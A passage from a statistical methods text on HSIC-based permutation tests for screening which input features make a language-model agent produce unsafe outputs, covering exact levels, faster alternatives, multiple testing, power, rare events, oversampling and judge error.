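2. Shuffle the outputs at random among the runs, leave the feature values in place, and compute HSIC again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $m$ shuffled values, $T_1, \ldots, T_m$.
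4. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as $T_0$, and call this number $b$.
5. Compute the p-value $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$, and flag the feature if $p$ is no larger than the chosen level.

*Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* shuffles the inputs instead of the outputs, which is equivalent because HSIC depends only on which values are paired. The test needs no new model runs or kernel values, since shuffling the outputs only reorders the rows and columns of the output table $L$.

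In the stated-goal example, 30 of the 40 unsafe events occurred in the 200 runs with a goal. A shuffle randomly assigns the 40 events to the 400 runs, so about 20 fall in the goal group. The shuffled HSIC matches or exceeds the observed value only if that group gets at least 30 or at most 10 events, and the probability of this is 0.0013. With 9,999 shuffles, $b$ would be about 13 and the p-value about 0.0014. The chi-squared formula gave 0.0009 because it approximates the distribution of a count with a smooth curve.

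### Why the level is exact

Suppose the runs are i.i.d. and the feature is independent of the output. The probability of the data set is then the product of the probabilities of all the feature values and all the outputs. Reordering the outputs doesn't change that product, so every pairing of the same values is equally likely. This property, a form of *exchangeability*, makes $T_0$ equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ values. With 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.05 or less only if $T_0$ is among the five largest of the 100 values, which has a probability of 5%.

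This argument works with small samples, any kernel and unknown distributions. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (Albert, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) proves that the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for any number of shuffles. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) gives the same guarantee for a generalisation of HSIC to more than two continuous variables.

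With discrete data, several shuffles can give the same HSIC value, so the false-alarm rate is often below the test's nominal level. For example, if 40 of 400 runs are unsafe and half of all 400 have a stated goal, a test at the 5% level flags an irrelevant goal only 2.9% of the time. A valid test can also be useless if there are too few runs. Four runs allow only 24 pairings, so even a perfect relation can't produce a p-value much below 0.04.

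The argument can fail if the tester allows only some shuffles. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the test is valid when the allowed shuffles form a mathematical group, meaning that each shuffle can be undone by another in the set and any two in a row amount to a single shuffle in the set. The set of all shuffles meets this condition, but the set of "balanced" shuffles, which take equal numbers from each old sample to make each new one, does not, and tests based on it produce too many false alarms. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) describes a similar failure for shuffles with restricted positions and fixes it by applying two independent restricted shuffles in succession. Exchangeability also fails if the runs are not independent.

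An imperfect judge does not necessarily cause false alarms. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (Sajadi, 2026) shows that independent measurement noise cannot make two unrelated variables look related, although it makes a real relation harder to detect. This result applies only if the judge's errors are independent of the feature. If the judge scores Finnish replies more harshly than equally harmful English ones, the language of the emails will influence the score, and the test will correctly detect that influence. More shuffles cannot show that the influence comes from the judge instead of the agent, so the tester would have to compare the judge's scores with human scores in each language.

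### Why the p-value has a "+1"

The original pairing is one of the possible pairings, so the formula counts it along with the shuffled ones. Many programs leave it out and report $b/m$, which is also how Zhang, Filippi and colleagues define the HSIC permutation p-value in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*. This ratio can be exactly zero, which would mean that chance could never produce the observed value.

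Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate the damage. For an irrelevant feature, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$, so a tester who uses $b/m$ at level $\alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1}$$

where $\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor$ is $m\alpha$ rounded down. At the 5% level, this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. The error is small for one feature at an ordinary level, but it grows at the strict levels that testers use when they screen many features. At a level of 0.25%, 100 shuffles give a false-alarm rate of 1%, four times what the tester intended.

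Phipson and Smyth give the example of a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have $b = 0$ and therefore a reported p-value of zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero is below every threshold. With the "+1", the smallest possible p-value is $1/1{,}001$, which is far above a threshold corrected for 30,000 tests.

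### Faster alternatives

Shuffling multiplies the computing cost by the number of shuffles. The oldest way to avoid this replaces the weighted sum above with a Gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two parameters. Gretton and colleagues choose the parameters so that the curve has the same mean and variance as $n\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}$ would have for an irrelevant feature:

$$\text{shape} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}])^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}})}, \qquad \text{scale} = \frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}})}{\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}]}$$

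We can estimate both moments from the tables $K$ and $L$ without shuffling. For the stated-goal example, the Gamma curve is the same as the chi-squared curve, so it gives a p-value of about 0.0009, compared with the exact 0.0013.

In the 2007 experiments on numerical data, the Gamma test performed identically to a test with 200 shuffles and took about a hundredth of the computation. Gretton and colleagues also tried both tests on small samples of English passages and their French translations. With ten pairs of paragraphs and a string kernel, the permutation test detected the relation every time, and the Gamma test never did. With 50 pairs the Gamma test detected it every time, but its false-alarm rate was close to zero instead of 5%, so the curve still did not fit. The Gamma test probably failed on text because the kernel gave different paragraphs a similarity near zero, which made the estimated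 variance too small. A tester who compares persona texts could have the same problem, and Gretton and colleagues recommend the permutation test for such data.

Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the Gamma curve converges to the right distribution as the sample grows. They prefer shuffling or a spectral test, which estimates the weights $\lambda_l$ from the eigenvalues of the two centred tables and then simulates the weighted sum. The spectral test has a better theoretical basis than the Gamma test, but finding the eigenvalues takes a lot of computation when the sample is large.

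R Documentation's *Tests of Independence based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC)*, the manual for a sensitivity-analysis package, recommends the 2007 Gamma test for samples of a few hundred runs or more. For smaller samples, it offers a version by Mohamed Reda El Amri and Amandine Marrel that uses formulas for the statistic's mean and variance over shuffles of the actual sample. This version avoids the large-sample approximation of the mean and variance, but still assumes a Gamma distribution. In the manual's example, 20 runs are too few for the 2007 test, while with 200 runs all the methods give very similar p-values.

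Stopping the shuffling early also saves time. If 90 of the first 200 shuffled values exceed the observed one, the p-value is near 0.45, and thousands more shuffles won't bring it below 0.05. El Amri and Marrel (2021), in *Optimized HSIC-based tests for sensitivity analysis*, propose three sequential tests. One stops when the estimated p-value is clearly above or below the threshold, another when the ranking of the features has settled, and the third when both have happened. The R package starts with 200 shuffles and allows up to 5,000 by default. The proof of the exact level assumes the tester chooses the number of shuffles in advance, so retesting borderline features with a fixed number is safer.

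The newest option needs neither shuffles nor a fitted curve. Laumann, Liu and Barahona (2026), in *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test*, go through the runs in order and compare each run only with the earlier ones. For run $i$, they compute

$$u_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j<i} \tilde{K}_{ij}\tilde{L}_{ij}$$

where $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ are the centred similarity tables. If the feature is irrelevant, each $u_i$ has an average very close to zero, whatever the earlier runs were. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and a version of the central limit theorem applies to it. The statistic

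$$\eta = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}}$$

therefore follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, whatever the distributions of the feature and the output. At the 5% level, the test flags the feature if $\eta$ exceeds 1.645.

Laumann and colleagues timed their test against a permutation test with 200 shuffles, using a graphics processor and variables with ten dimensions.

| Runs | Permutation test | Martingale test | Speed-up |
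|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.028 s | 0.0011 s | 25× |
| 1,000 | 0.029 s | 0.0012 s | 24× |
| 2,000 | 0.034 s | 0.0013 s | 26× |

The speed-up rose to 60 times at 16,000 runs. In samples large enough for an accurate false-alarm rate, the two tests had essentially the same power. With one or ten dimensions and at least 500 runs, both detected the relation almost every time once its strength reached 0.2 on the experiment's scale from 0 to 1. An earlier test that avoids shuffling by splitting the sample in half had less power in small samples but similar power by 8,000 runs.

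The martingale test is much less reliable for long vectors. With one-dimensional variables, its false-alarm rate stayed between 1.5% and 6% at every sample size from 10 to 16,000. With 500 dimensions, the rate was 36% at 500 runs and still 7% at 16,000. The paper's rule of thumb is that the number of dimensions should not exceed $n^{0.875}$, where $n$ is the number of runs. For 500 runs, the limit is about 230. Many text embeddings are longer than that, so the martingale test is unsuitable for the persona text in the office-assistant example. The test's result also depends on the order of the runs, so the tester must fix that order before seeing any results.

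| Method | Suitable number of runs | Computing cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Any | One HSIC value per shuffle | Slowest |
| Sequential permutation | Any | Fewer shuffles in clear cases | Number of shuffles not fixed in advance |
| Gamma, 2007 version | A few hundred or more | No shuffles | Can fail on texts |
| Gamma, finite-sample version | Fewer than a few hundred | No shuffles | Assumes a Gamma shape |
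| Martingale | Any for single numbers, thousands for long vectors | No shuffles | False alarms with long vectors |

The time saved by the faster tests hardly matters when testing language-model agents. At the speed Laumann and colleagues measured, 9,999 shuffles for each of 20 features would take about half a minute, far less than 500 runs of the agent would take. The permutation test is therefore the sensible default. The faster tests are useful when a tester repeats the whole screen thousands of times on simulated data, for example to estimate the screen's power.

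Very large samples cause a different problem, because the similarity tables become too large. A single table for the 628,653 runs that Järviniemi and colleagues collected would have about 395 billion entries. Zhang and colleagues avoid full tables by approximating HSIC, either by averaging it over small blocks of runs or by replacing each kernel with a limited number of numerical transformations. In their simulations, these approximations performed comparably to the full tests and used much less time and memory.

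### Combining several bandwidths

A permutation test has the correct false positive rate with any bandwidth, but with a poorly chosen bandwidth it can still miss a strong relation, as in the example with three deadlines. A tester who doesn't know the shape of the relation can try several bandwidths and combine the results in one test.

Suppose the tester picks bandwidths of 2, 6, 20, 60 and 200 hours before looking at the results. The tester computes HSIC at all five bandwidths for the original data and for each of 999 shuffles, which gives a table with 1,000 rows and five columns. Values from different bandwidths are not on the same scale, so the tester converts each one to a p-value by its rank within its column. The smallest p-value in each row measures the strongest evidence of dependence in that data set at any of the five bandwidths. The final p-value is the share of the 1,000 rows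 whose smallest p-value is at most that of the original row.

This procedure keeps the exact level because it applies the same five tests to the shuffled data sets as to the original, so testing at five bandwidths doesn't make a false positive more likely. The combined test usually has more power than a Bonferroni correction, which would run each test at 1%, because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results and the shuffles take that similarity into account.

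Albert and colleagues give a theoretical reason to combine bandwidths. They measure a test's quality by how far the joint distribution must be from independence before the test reliably detects the dependence. The best bandwidth by this standard depends on how smooth the relation is, which the tester doesn't know. Their combined test comes close to the best achievable performance over a wide range of smoothness without needing to know the smoothness. The theory covers only continuous variables, which include a deadline but not a language or a yes-or-no event. *Efficient Aggregated Kernel Tests using Incomplete U-statistics* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2022) develops faster combined tests, including one for HSIC. An incomplete U-statistic averages over only some pairs of runs, which saves time but loses some power.

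### Tuning a kernel on the data it will test

Suppose a tester tries ten bandwidths and reports only the smallest p-value. At a level of 5%, the false-alarm rate would be about 40% if the ten results were independent. In practice the results are correlated, so the rate would be lower, but still above 5%. The rate also rises if the tester chooses the embedding model that makes a persona look most influential, or moves the cut-off for an unsafe event from 7 to 6 because that makes more features significant.

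A bandwidth based on the standard deviation of the deadlines, or on the median distance between them, leaves the test exact. Neither quantity depends on which output belongs to which deadline, so both stay the same after every shuffle. If the choice of bandwidth uses the pairing of features and outputs, the test may no longer be exact.

One remedy is to split the data, using 250 of the 500 runs to choose a kernel and the other 250 to test with it. Sajadi uses such a split to keep the choice of kernel separate from an exact permutation test, so the test shuffles only runs that were not used to choose the kernel. However, testing on only half of the runs can lose more power than the better kernel gains.

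The other remedy is to repeat the tuning for every shuffle. The tester shuffles the outputs, searches for the best kernel on the shuffled data in the same way as on the original data, and records the resulting HSIC value. This makes the search part of the test statistic, so the shuffling accounts for it. The method uses all the runs, but it is slow if the search involves training a model. The combined test above is a fast example because it searches over only five bandwidths.

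### Testing many features at once

If none of the 20 features matters, testing each one at the 5% level has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of producing at least one false alarm.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less, the tester flags a feature only if its p-value is at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. A permutation test can't produce a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, so it needs at least 399 shuffles to reach this threshold. In practice, 399 is too few, because a single unlucky shuffle is enough to make the test miss a real effect. The stated goal has an exact p-value of 0.0013, which passes. But with 399 shuffles, there is a 40% probability that at least one reaches the observed HSIC and raises the reported p-value to 0.005 or more. With 9,999 shuffles, the probability that the reported p-value exceeds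 the threshold is below 1%.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer features. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/20$, the next with $0.05/19$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. There is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, though it is simpler to explain.

*False-discovery control* is more lenient. It limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged features. For a 5% limit, the usual procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/20$, and flags the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. It is valid for independent tests and some kinds of dependent ones.

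The table applies these methods to invented results for the office assistant. The 13 features that it leaves out all have p-values above 0.15.

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False-discovery control | 5%, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 0.0004 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Stated goal | 0.0013 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Deadline | 0.0027 | – | Flag | Flag | Flag |
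| Persona text | 0.0090 | – | – | Flag | Flag |
| Prompt length | 0.0120 | – | – | Flag | Flag |
| Email language | 0.0300 | – | – | – | Flag |
| Time of day | 0.0800 | – | – | – | – |

The tester could therefore flag anywhere from two to six features from the same data, depending on which errors they want to limit. They should choose the method before seeing the p-values.

### Which error is worse in a safety screen

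In a safety screen, missing an influential feature is usually worse than flagging an irrelevant one. A false alarm leads to some extra runs, which will probably show that the feature is irrelevant. A tester who misses a feature may hold it at one value in all later tests. For example, if the missed feature is the presence of a human reviewer and every later test includes one, the tests won't show what the agent does without a reviewer.

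Engineers in nuclear safety use lenient thresholds for a similar reason. Marrel and Iooss (2026), in *Active subspace embedding for parsimonious gaussian process surrogates*, suggest keeping every input with a p-value up to 0.10 or 0.15, or adjusting the threshold so that no more than about 20 inputs remain. They screened the 27 inputs of a simulated loss-of-coolant accident with 1,000 runs. A threshold of 0.10 left ten inputs, which they used to build a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's output. On new runs, it explained 92.9% of the output's variance, compared with 93.6% for a surrogate with all 27 inputs, though its stated margins of error were less accurate. The 17 rejected inputs therefore added little to the surrogate's overall predictions, but they could still matter for the most dangerous outcomes, which account for only a small part of the variance.

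A lenient threshold produces more false alarms: at 0.15, a screen of 20 irrelevant features flags three on average. A screen that flags most features saves no work. False alarms matter more when the result is a public claim, such as that an agent becomes dangerous when it has a goal, or when a developer will redesign a product because of the result.

Testing in two stages addresses both concerns. The tester first screens all the features at a level of 10% or 15%, then collects new runs and applies Holm's method to only the flagged features. In the invented example, seven features would pass a first screen at 10%, so the strictest threshold in the second stage would be $0.05/7$, or about 0.007, instead of 0.0025. The second stage needs new runs because the first 500 were used to pick the features, and retesting on them would repeat the mistake of tuning and testing on the same data.

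### What a non-significant result means

A p-value above the threshold is reassuring only if the test has enough power. The table gives the test's approximate power to flag the stated goal as an influential feature in 400 runs, half of them with a goal, for two possible effects and three significance levels. The lowest level is the Bonferroni threshold for 20 features.

| Unsafe runs with and without a goal | Level 15% | Level 5% | Level 0.25% |
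|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 97% | 92% | 62% |
| 12% and 8% | 46% | 27% | 5% |

These figures come from a normal approximation, and the exact permutation test has slightly less power. More than a third of the time, a Bonferroni screen misses even a goal that triples the risk, and it nearly always misses one that raises the risk by half, from 8% to 12%. Power falls further when unsafe events are rarer.

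Suppose the 400 runs had produced 24 unsafe events with a goal and 16 without. The permutation p-value would be 0.24, and no method above would flag the goal. But an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in risk runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a ten-point increase in risk. Listing the goal under "no influence" would hide the possible increase.

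A tester should therefore report the smallest effect the screen would probably have detected for each feature it did not flag. With 400 runs, an average risk of 10% and a significance level of 5%, the test has 80% power to detect a difference of about eight points, such as 14% against 6%. If a smaller difference would matter, the tester needs more runs before dismissing the feature.

A single difference in risk can't summarize the effect of a deadline or a persona text, but the tester can estimate the test's power by simulation. The tester assumes a pattern, such as a 15% risk at the shortest and longest deadlines and 5% in between, generates 1,000 artificial data sets of 500 runs each from it, and counts how often the test flags the deadline. The resulting estimate applies only to the assumed pattern.

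## Testing for unsafe outputs, which are often rare

A feature can change what an agent does without making it any more or less safe. For example, the language of the emails changes the language of the replies. Testing a harm score instead of the full output doesn't fully solve this problem, because a persona text that moves scores from 0 to 2 changes their distribution without causing any unsafe events. To find the features that matter for safety, the test has to target the unsafe event itself.

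### Target HSIC and conditional HSIC

*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) distinguishes a feature's influence on whether an output falls in a critical set, here the unsafe outputs, from its influence on the outputs within that set. *Statistical developments for target and conditional sensitivity analysis* (Marrel and Chabridon, 2021) provides practical HSIC tools for studying both kinds of influence with small samples.

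*Target HSIC* is the HSIC between a feature $X$ and whether the output is unsafe. The tester replaces each output $Y$ with a label $Z$, which is 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and computes $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z)$. The null hypothesis is that the feature and the label are independent, which means the unsafe rate is the same at every value of the feature.

*Conditional HSIC* is the ordinary HSIC between a feature and the output, computed after discarding the safe runs. The null hypothesis is that, among unsafe runs, the feature carries no information about the output. The output could be the harm score, which ranges from 7 to 10 for unsafe runs, or the type of harm, such as leaking data or deleting files.

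Target HSIC and conditional HSIC can give opposite results. Suppose a stated goal triples the unsafe rate but has no effect on how bad the unsafe outputs are. Its target HSIC is positive and its conditional HSIC is zero. Now suppose permission to email people outside the company raises the harm score of unsafe outputs from 7 to 10 but leaves the unsafe rate unchanged. Its target HSIC is zero and its conditional HSIC is positive.

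Raguet and Marrel give a mathematical example in which the ranking reverses. The output is the smaller of two independent inputs, one with a standard normal distribution and the other with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The critical set contains the highest tenth of the outputs, those above 0.62. An output falls in this set only when both inputs exceed 0.62. The normal input does so less often (27% of the time, against 38%), so it has more influence on whether the output is critical. Within the critical set, the uniform input has more influence on the output because, unlike the normal input, it can't exceed 1 and so is more often the smaller of the two. The target and conditional HSIC indices reproduced this reversal in 100 samples of 1,000 runs each.

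Conditional HSIC needs careful interpretation because selecting the unsafe runs can create correlations between features that the tester drew independently. Suppose the agent causes harm only if it has a stated goal or can make payments, and the harm score is 10 if it can make payments and 7 otherwise. Every unsafe run without a goal then involves payments and scores 10, while some unsafe runs with a goal score 7 and others score 10. Conditional HSIC therefore links the goal to severity, although stating a goal never changes the severity of an unsafe output.

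Target HSIC is usually better for a first safety screen because the tester wants to know what makes unsafe outputs happen. Conditional HSIC also uses only the unsafe runs, which would be five runs out of 500 if 1% are unsafe. It becomes useful once the tester has collected many unsafe outputs and wants to know what makes some of them worse. Engineers often compute both, as Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024) did for a nuclear simulator in *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*.

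### What target HSIC compares

For a yes-or-no label, target HSIC has a simple form. The derivation starts from HSIC as a sum of squared covariances between transformations $\varphi_l$ of the feature and $\psi_m$ of the output. A transformation of a label that is only ever 0 or 1 can be written as

$$\psi_m(Z) = \psi_m(0) + Z\,[\psi_m(1) - \psi_m(0)]$$

so each covariance is $\psi_m(1) - \psi_m(0)$ times $\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_l(X), Z)$. Squaring and summing over $m$ gives a constant that depends only on the output kernel:

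$$c = \ell(1,1) + \ell(0,0) - 2\,\ell(0,1)$$

If $p$ is the unsafe rate, the remaining covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_l(X), Z) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi_l(X) \mid \text{unsafe}] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_l(X) \mid \text{safe}]\big)$$

The squares of the differences in brackets add up to the squared MMD between the feature's distribution in unsafe runs and its distribution in safe runs. Therefore

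$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z) = c\,p^2(1-p)^2\;\mathrm{MMD}^2(X \text{ in unsafe runs},\ X \text{ in safe runs})$$

The same identity holds for the standard sample estimate. In the example with 400 runs, 75% of the unsafe runs had a stated goal, compared with 47% of the safe runs. With the kernel "1 if equal, else 0", the squared MMD is $2 \times (0.750 - 0.472)^2 = 0.154$ and $c$ is 2. The unsafe rate is 10%, so HSIC is $2 \times 0.0081 \times 0.154 = 0.0025$, as before.

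The choice of output kernel therefore doesn't affect the permutation test's p-value, as long as the kernel distinguishes the two labels. It changes only $c$, which multiplies the observed value and every shuffled value alike. OpenTURNS advises using a special kernel for yes-or-no outputs, but a permutation test doesn't need one. The choice of feature kernel still matters.

The identity also shows that target HSIC compares two groups of inputs, those that led to unsafe outputs and those that did not. Raguet and Marrel trace this idea, which is much older than HSIC, to a 1980 method by Spear and Hornberger in environmental science. That method measures the largest gap between an input's cumulative distributions in the two groups. Raguet and Marrel consider this gap particularly unsuitable for categorical inputs. The MMD can handle them, so the tester can compare the personas that preceded unsafe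 outputs with those that did not.

Target HSIC values from models with different unsafe rates are not comparable, because target HSIC includes the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the unsafe rate. If one model is unsafe in 10% of runs and another in 1%, and the inputs of unsafe and safe runs differ by the same amount in both, the first model's HSIC is about 83 times as large as the second's.

### How many unsafe runs a screen needs

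The precision of a comparison between two groups depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Once there are thousands of safe runs, adding more barely improves the precision, because they only add detail about the inputs that don't cause harm.

With very few unsafe runs, a test may be unable to flag any feature. Suppose half of 500 runs have a stated goal and five runs are unsafe. Even if all five have a goal, the permutation p-value is 0.06. An evenly split yes-or-no feature like this one needs at least six unsafe runs, all with the same value, to pass the 5% level, and at least ten to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20 features.

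To estimate how many runs are enough, the tester can use the standard formula for comparing two rates. For a yes-or-no feature that splits the runs evenly, with unsafe rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at its two values, the total number of runs is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{level}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, $z_{\text{level}} = 1.96$ and $z_{\text{power}} = 0.84$. Detecting a difference between unsafe-output rates of 5% and 15% then takes about 275 runs, while 0.5% and 1.5% takes about 3,100. In both cases, the feature triples the risk and the runs contain roughly 30 unsafe outputs. When unsafe outputs are rare, the number of them needed depends on the ratio of the two rates and hardly at all on how rare they are.

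| Effect of the feature | Unsafe outputs needed, 5% level | Unsafe outputs needed, 0.25% level | Runs if 1% are unsafe, 5% level | Runs if 0.1% are unsafe, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the risk | 30 | 60 | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| Doubles the risk | 70 | 135 | 7,000 | 71,000 |
| Raises the risk by half | 195 | 370 | 19,400 | 196,000 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, and the exact permutation test needs slightly more runs. The unsafe outputs must come from independently drawn inputs, since 30 unsafe outputs from repeated runs of one prompt provide little evidence about the features' influence.

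Reliability engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often a system fails. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) states that estimating a failure probability near $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs by plain random sampling. For a 1% failure rate, that is 10,000 runs, about 100 of which fail. Screening for a feature that triples the risk takes fewer runs, but 500 is still far too few for an event with a 1% rate.

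### Graded scores and smooth weights

The easiest remedy is to use the information in the harm score that the yes-or-no label omits. With a cut-off of 7, scores of 6 and 0 get the same label, although the agent came much closer to an unsafe output when it scored 6.

Suppose 1% of runs score 7 or more, 10% score 4 or more, and a stated goal triples both rates. With 500 runs, a test on the unsafe event (a score of 7 or more) flags the goal only about 7% of the time, while a test on scores of 4 or more flags it about 96% of the time. Testing the graded harm score directly also uses these near misses, and the tester doesn't have to lower the cut-off.

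The drawback is that the test no longer concerns only the unsafe event. It may flag a feature that changes scores only within the range 0 to 3. It can also miss a feature that affects only the highest scores, because most of the variation comes from the many low scores.

Raguet and Marrel propose a compromise, which is to replace the label with a *smooth weight* that decays with distance from the unsafe set:

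$$w(Y) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(Y)}{s}\right)$$

Here $d(Y)$ is the distance from the output to the nearest unsafe one, and $s$ controls how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. Every unsafe output has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. For a harm score with a cut-off of 7, the distance of a safe output is 7 minus its score. With $s = 1$, scores of 6, 5 and 0 have weights of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.001. The tester then computes HSIC between the feature and $w(Y)$, using a kernel for numerical data on the weights.

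Raguet and Marrel set $s$ to a fifth of the output's standard deviation, so the weight is close to zero one standard deviation away from the critical set. That rule suits a continuous simulator output better than a whole-number harm score. If most runs score 0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the rule gives $s = 0.3$ and a score of 6 has a weight of only 0.04, so the smooth weight differs little from the yes-or-no label. A tester with whole-number scores should instead choose $s$ based on how much a near miss ought to count, before looking at any p-values.

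The evidence on how much smoothing helps is mixed. Marrel and Chabridon recommend it for low-probability critical events, where it reduces the variability of the estimates. In Raguet and Marrel's experiments, it made the conditional indices more precise, but the results for target indices were less clear. Smoothed target indices varied less in the two-input example, but this may be because they partly measured influence on the output as a whole. On the Ishigami function, smoothing gave the target indices no particular advantage. The critical set in these experiments was the highest tenth of the outputs, so the results don't show how smoothing affects estimates for an event with a 1% rate.

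A smooth weight also changes the null hypothesis. R Documentation's *sensiHSIC {sensitivity}* explains that the target test then tests whether the feature is independent of $w(Y)$. A persona text that raises scores from 0 to 5 but never to 7 violates this hypothesis without affecting the unsafe event. Users of the R package can run into this without choosing a smooth weight, because the same page lists a one-sided exponential weight as the default for target indices. A reasonable approach is to use a smooth weight in a first, lenient screen and then test the flagged features on new runs with the yes-or-no label.

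The manual advises against smooth weights in conditional HSIC tests because they count safe runs near the cut-off as partly unsafe. OpenTURNS's *The HSIC sensitivity indices* uses smooth weights in both the target and conditional analyses of its worked example, which has 100 runs of the Ishigami function. The third input has a p-value of 0.28 in the target analysis and 0.01 in the conditional one. Because of the smooth weight, the conditional p-value is evidence about outputs near the critical set as well as inside it.

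### Discarding surplus safe runs

Since extra safe runs add little, the tester can also discard most of them. Compared with having unlimited safe runs, keeping ten random safe runs per unsafe run raises the squared standard error of the comparison by only about 10%, while keeping one doubles it.

This reduces the computation needed for the test, but not the number of model runs. For example, with 100,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe, each similarity table would have 10 billion entries. Keeping the 100 unsafe runs and 1,000 of the safe ones reduces each table to about 1.2 million entries. It also leaves fewer persona texts to embed.

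The permutation test remains valid if the tester chooses which safe runs to keep at random. If the feature is independent of the unsafe event, the two groups still have the same distribution of feature values, so shuffling the labels is justified. This reasoning would not hold if the tester chose safe runs that resemble the unsafe ones. The tester also needs to record the original unsafe rate, because it can't be recovered from the reduced sample alone.

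### Oversampling risky inputs

A tester can get more unsafe outputs from the same number of runs by sampling risky inputs more often. Suppose a pilot study suggests that the office assistant causes most harm when nobody reviews its actions. The tester could then leave out human review in 90% of the runs instead of half.

The gain from one such feature is limited. If half the runs originally had no review, removing review from every run can at most double the unsafe rate. If the unsafe rate is 1.8% without review and 0.2% with it, the original design would produce about five unsafe outputs in 500 runs, and a design with no review in 90% of runs would produce about eight. A large gain requires favouring the risky values of several features at once.

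If the tester still draws all the features independently, the ordinary permutation test needs no correction. A feature that never influences the output is independent of it under any such distribution, so the false-alarm rate for such features stays at the chosen level. However, the test now checks for dependence under the new distribution.

To get results for the original distribution, the tester must reweight the runs. Each run's weight is the probability of its inputs under the original distribution divided by their probability under the new one. In the 90% design, a run without review has a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and a run with review has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Weighted HSIC replaces the averages in HSIC with weighted averages.

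Unequal weights waste information. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators*, which estimates HSIC for one input distribution from runs drawn under another, warns that more variable weights require more runs. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of run $i$. The table gives its approximate value for 500 runs when the tester oversamples the risky values of yes-or-no features that were originally split evenly.

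| Share of runs with each risky value | One feature oversampled | Four features oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 375 | 158 |
| 90% | 180 | 8 |

The loss is smaller for the unsafe runs, which tend to come from the oversampled inputs and so have similar weights. But in the most extreme design, a few runs with very large weights can determine the result, so moderate oversampling is safer. The tester should also never drop a value entirely, because weighting can't make up for missing runs.

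Reweighting also means that the ordinary permutation test no longer exactly controls the false-alarm rate. A feature can be independent of the output under the original distribution but not under the one the tester sampled, so shuffling no longer simulates the right null hypothesis. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* uses a Gamma approximation for the weighted statistic instead. *A Kernel Test for Causal Association* (2021) developed another weighted HSIC test that corrects for confounding variables, and found that its false-alarm rate was correct on simulated data. That test has to estimate its weights, but a tester who designed the input distribution knows them exactly.

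Monteiro and colleagues describe more elaborate methods from reliability engineering. Some of these move step by step towards the inputs that cause failures. They could produce many unsafe outputs, but each step depends on earlier results, so the runs are not an i.i.d. sample.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge labels every output correctly. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe outputs that it labels unsafe, and its *specificity* is the share of safe outputs that it labels safe. If these are the same at every value of the feature, then

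$$P(\text{labelled unsafe} \mid X) = (1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid X)$$

Errors of this kind add a constant to the unsafe rate and shrink every difference in it by the same factor. HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, so it shrinks by the square of that factor:

$$(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2$$

For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this is $0.85^2 = 0.72$. A feature with no effect still has an HSIC of zero.

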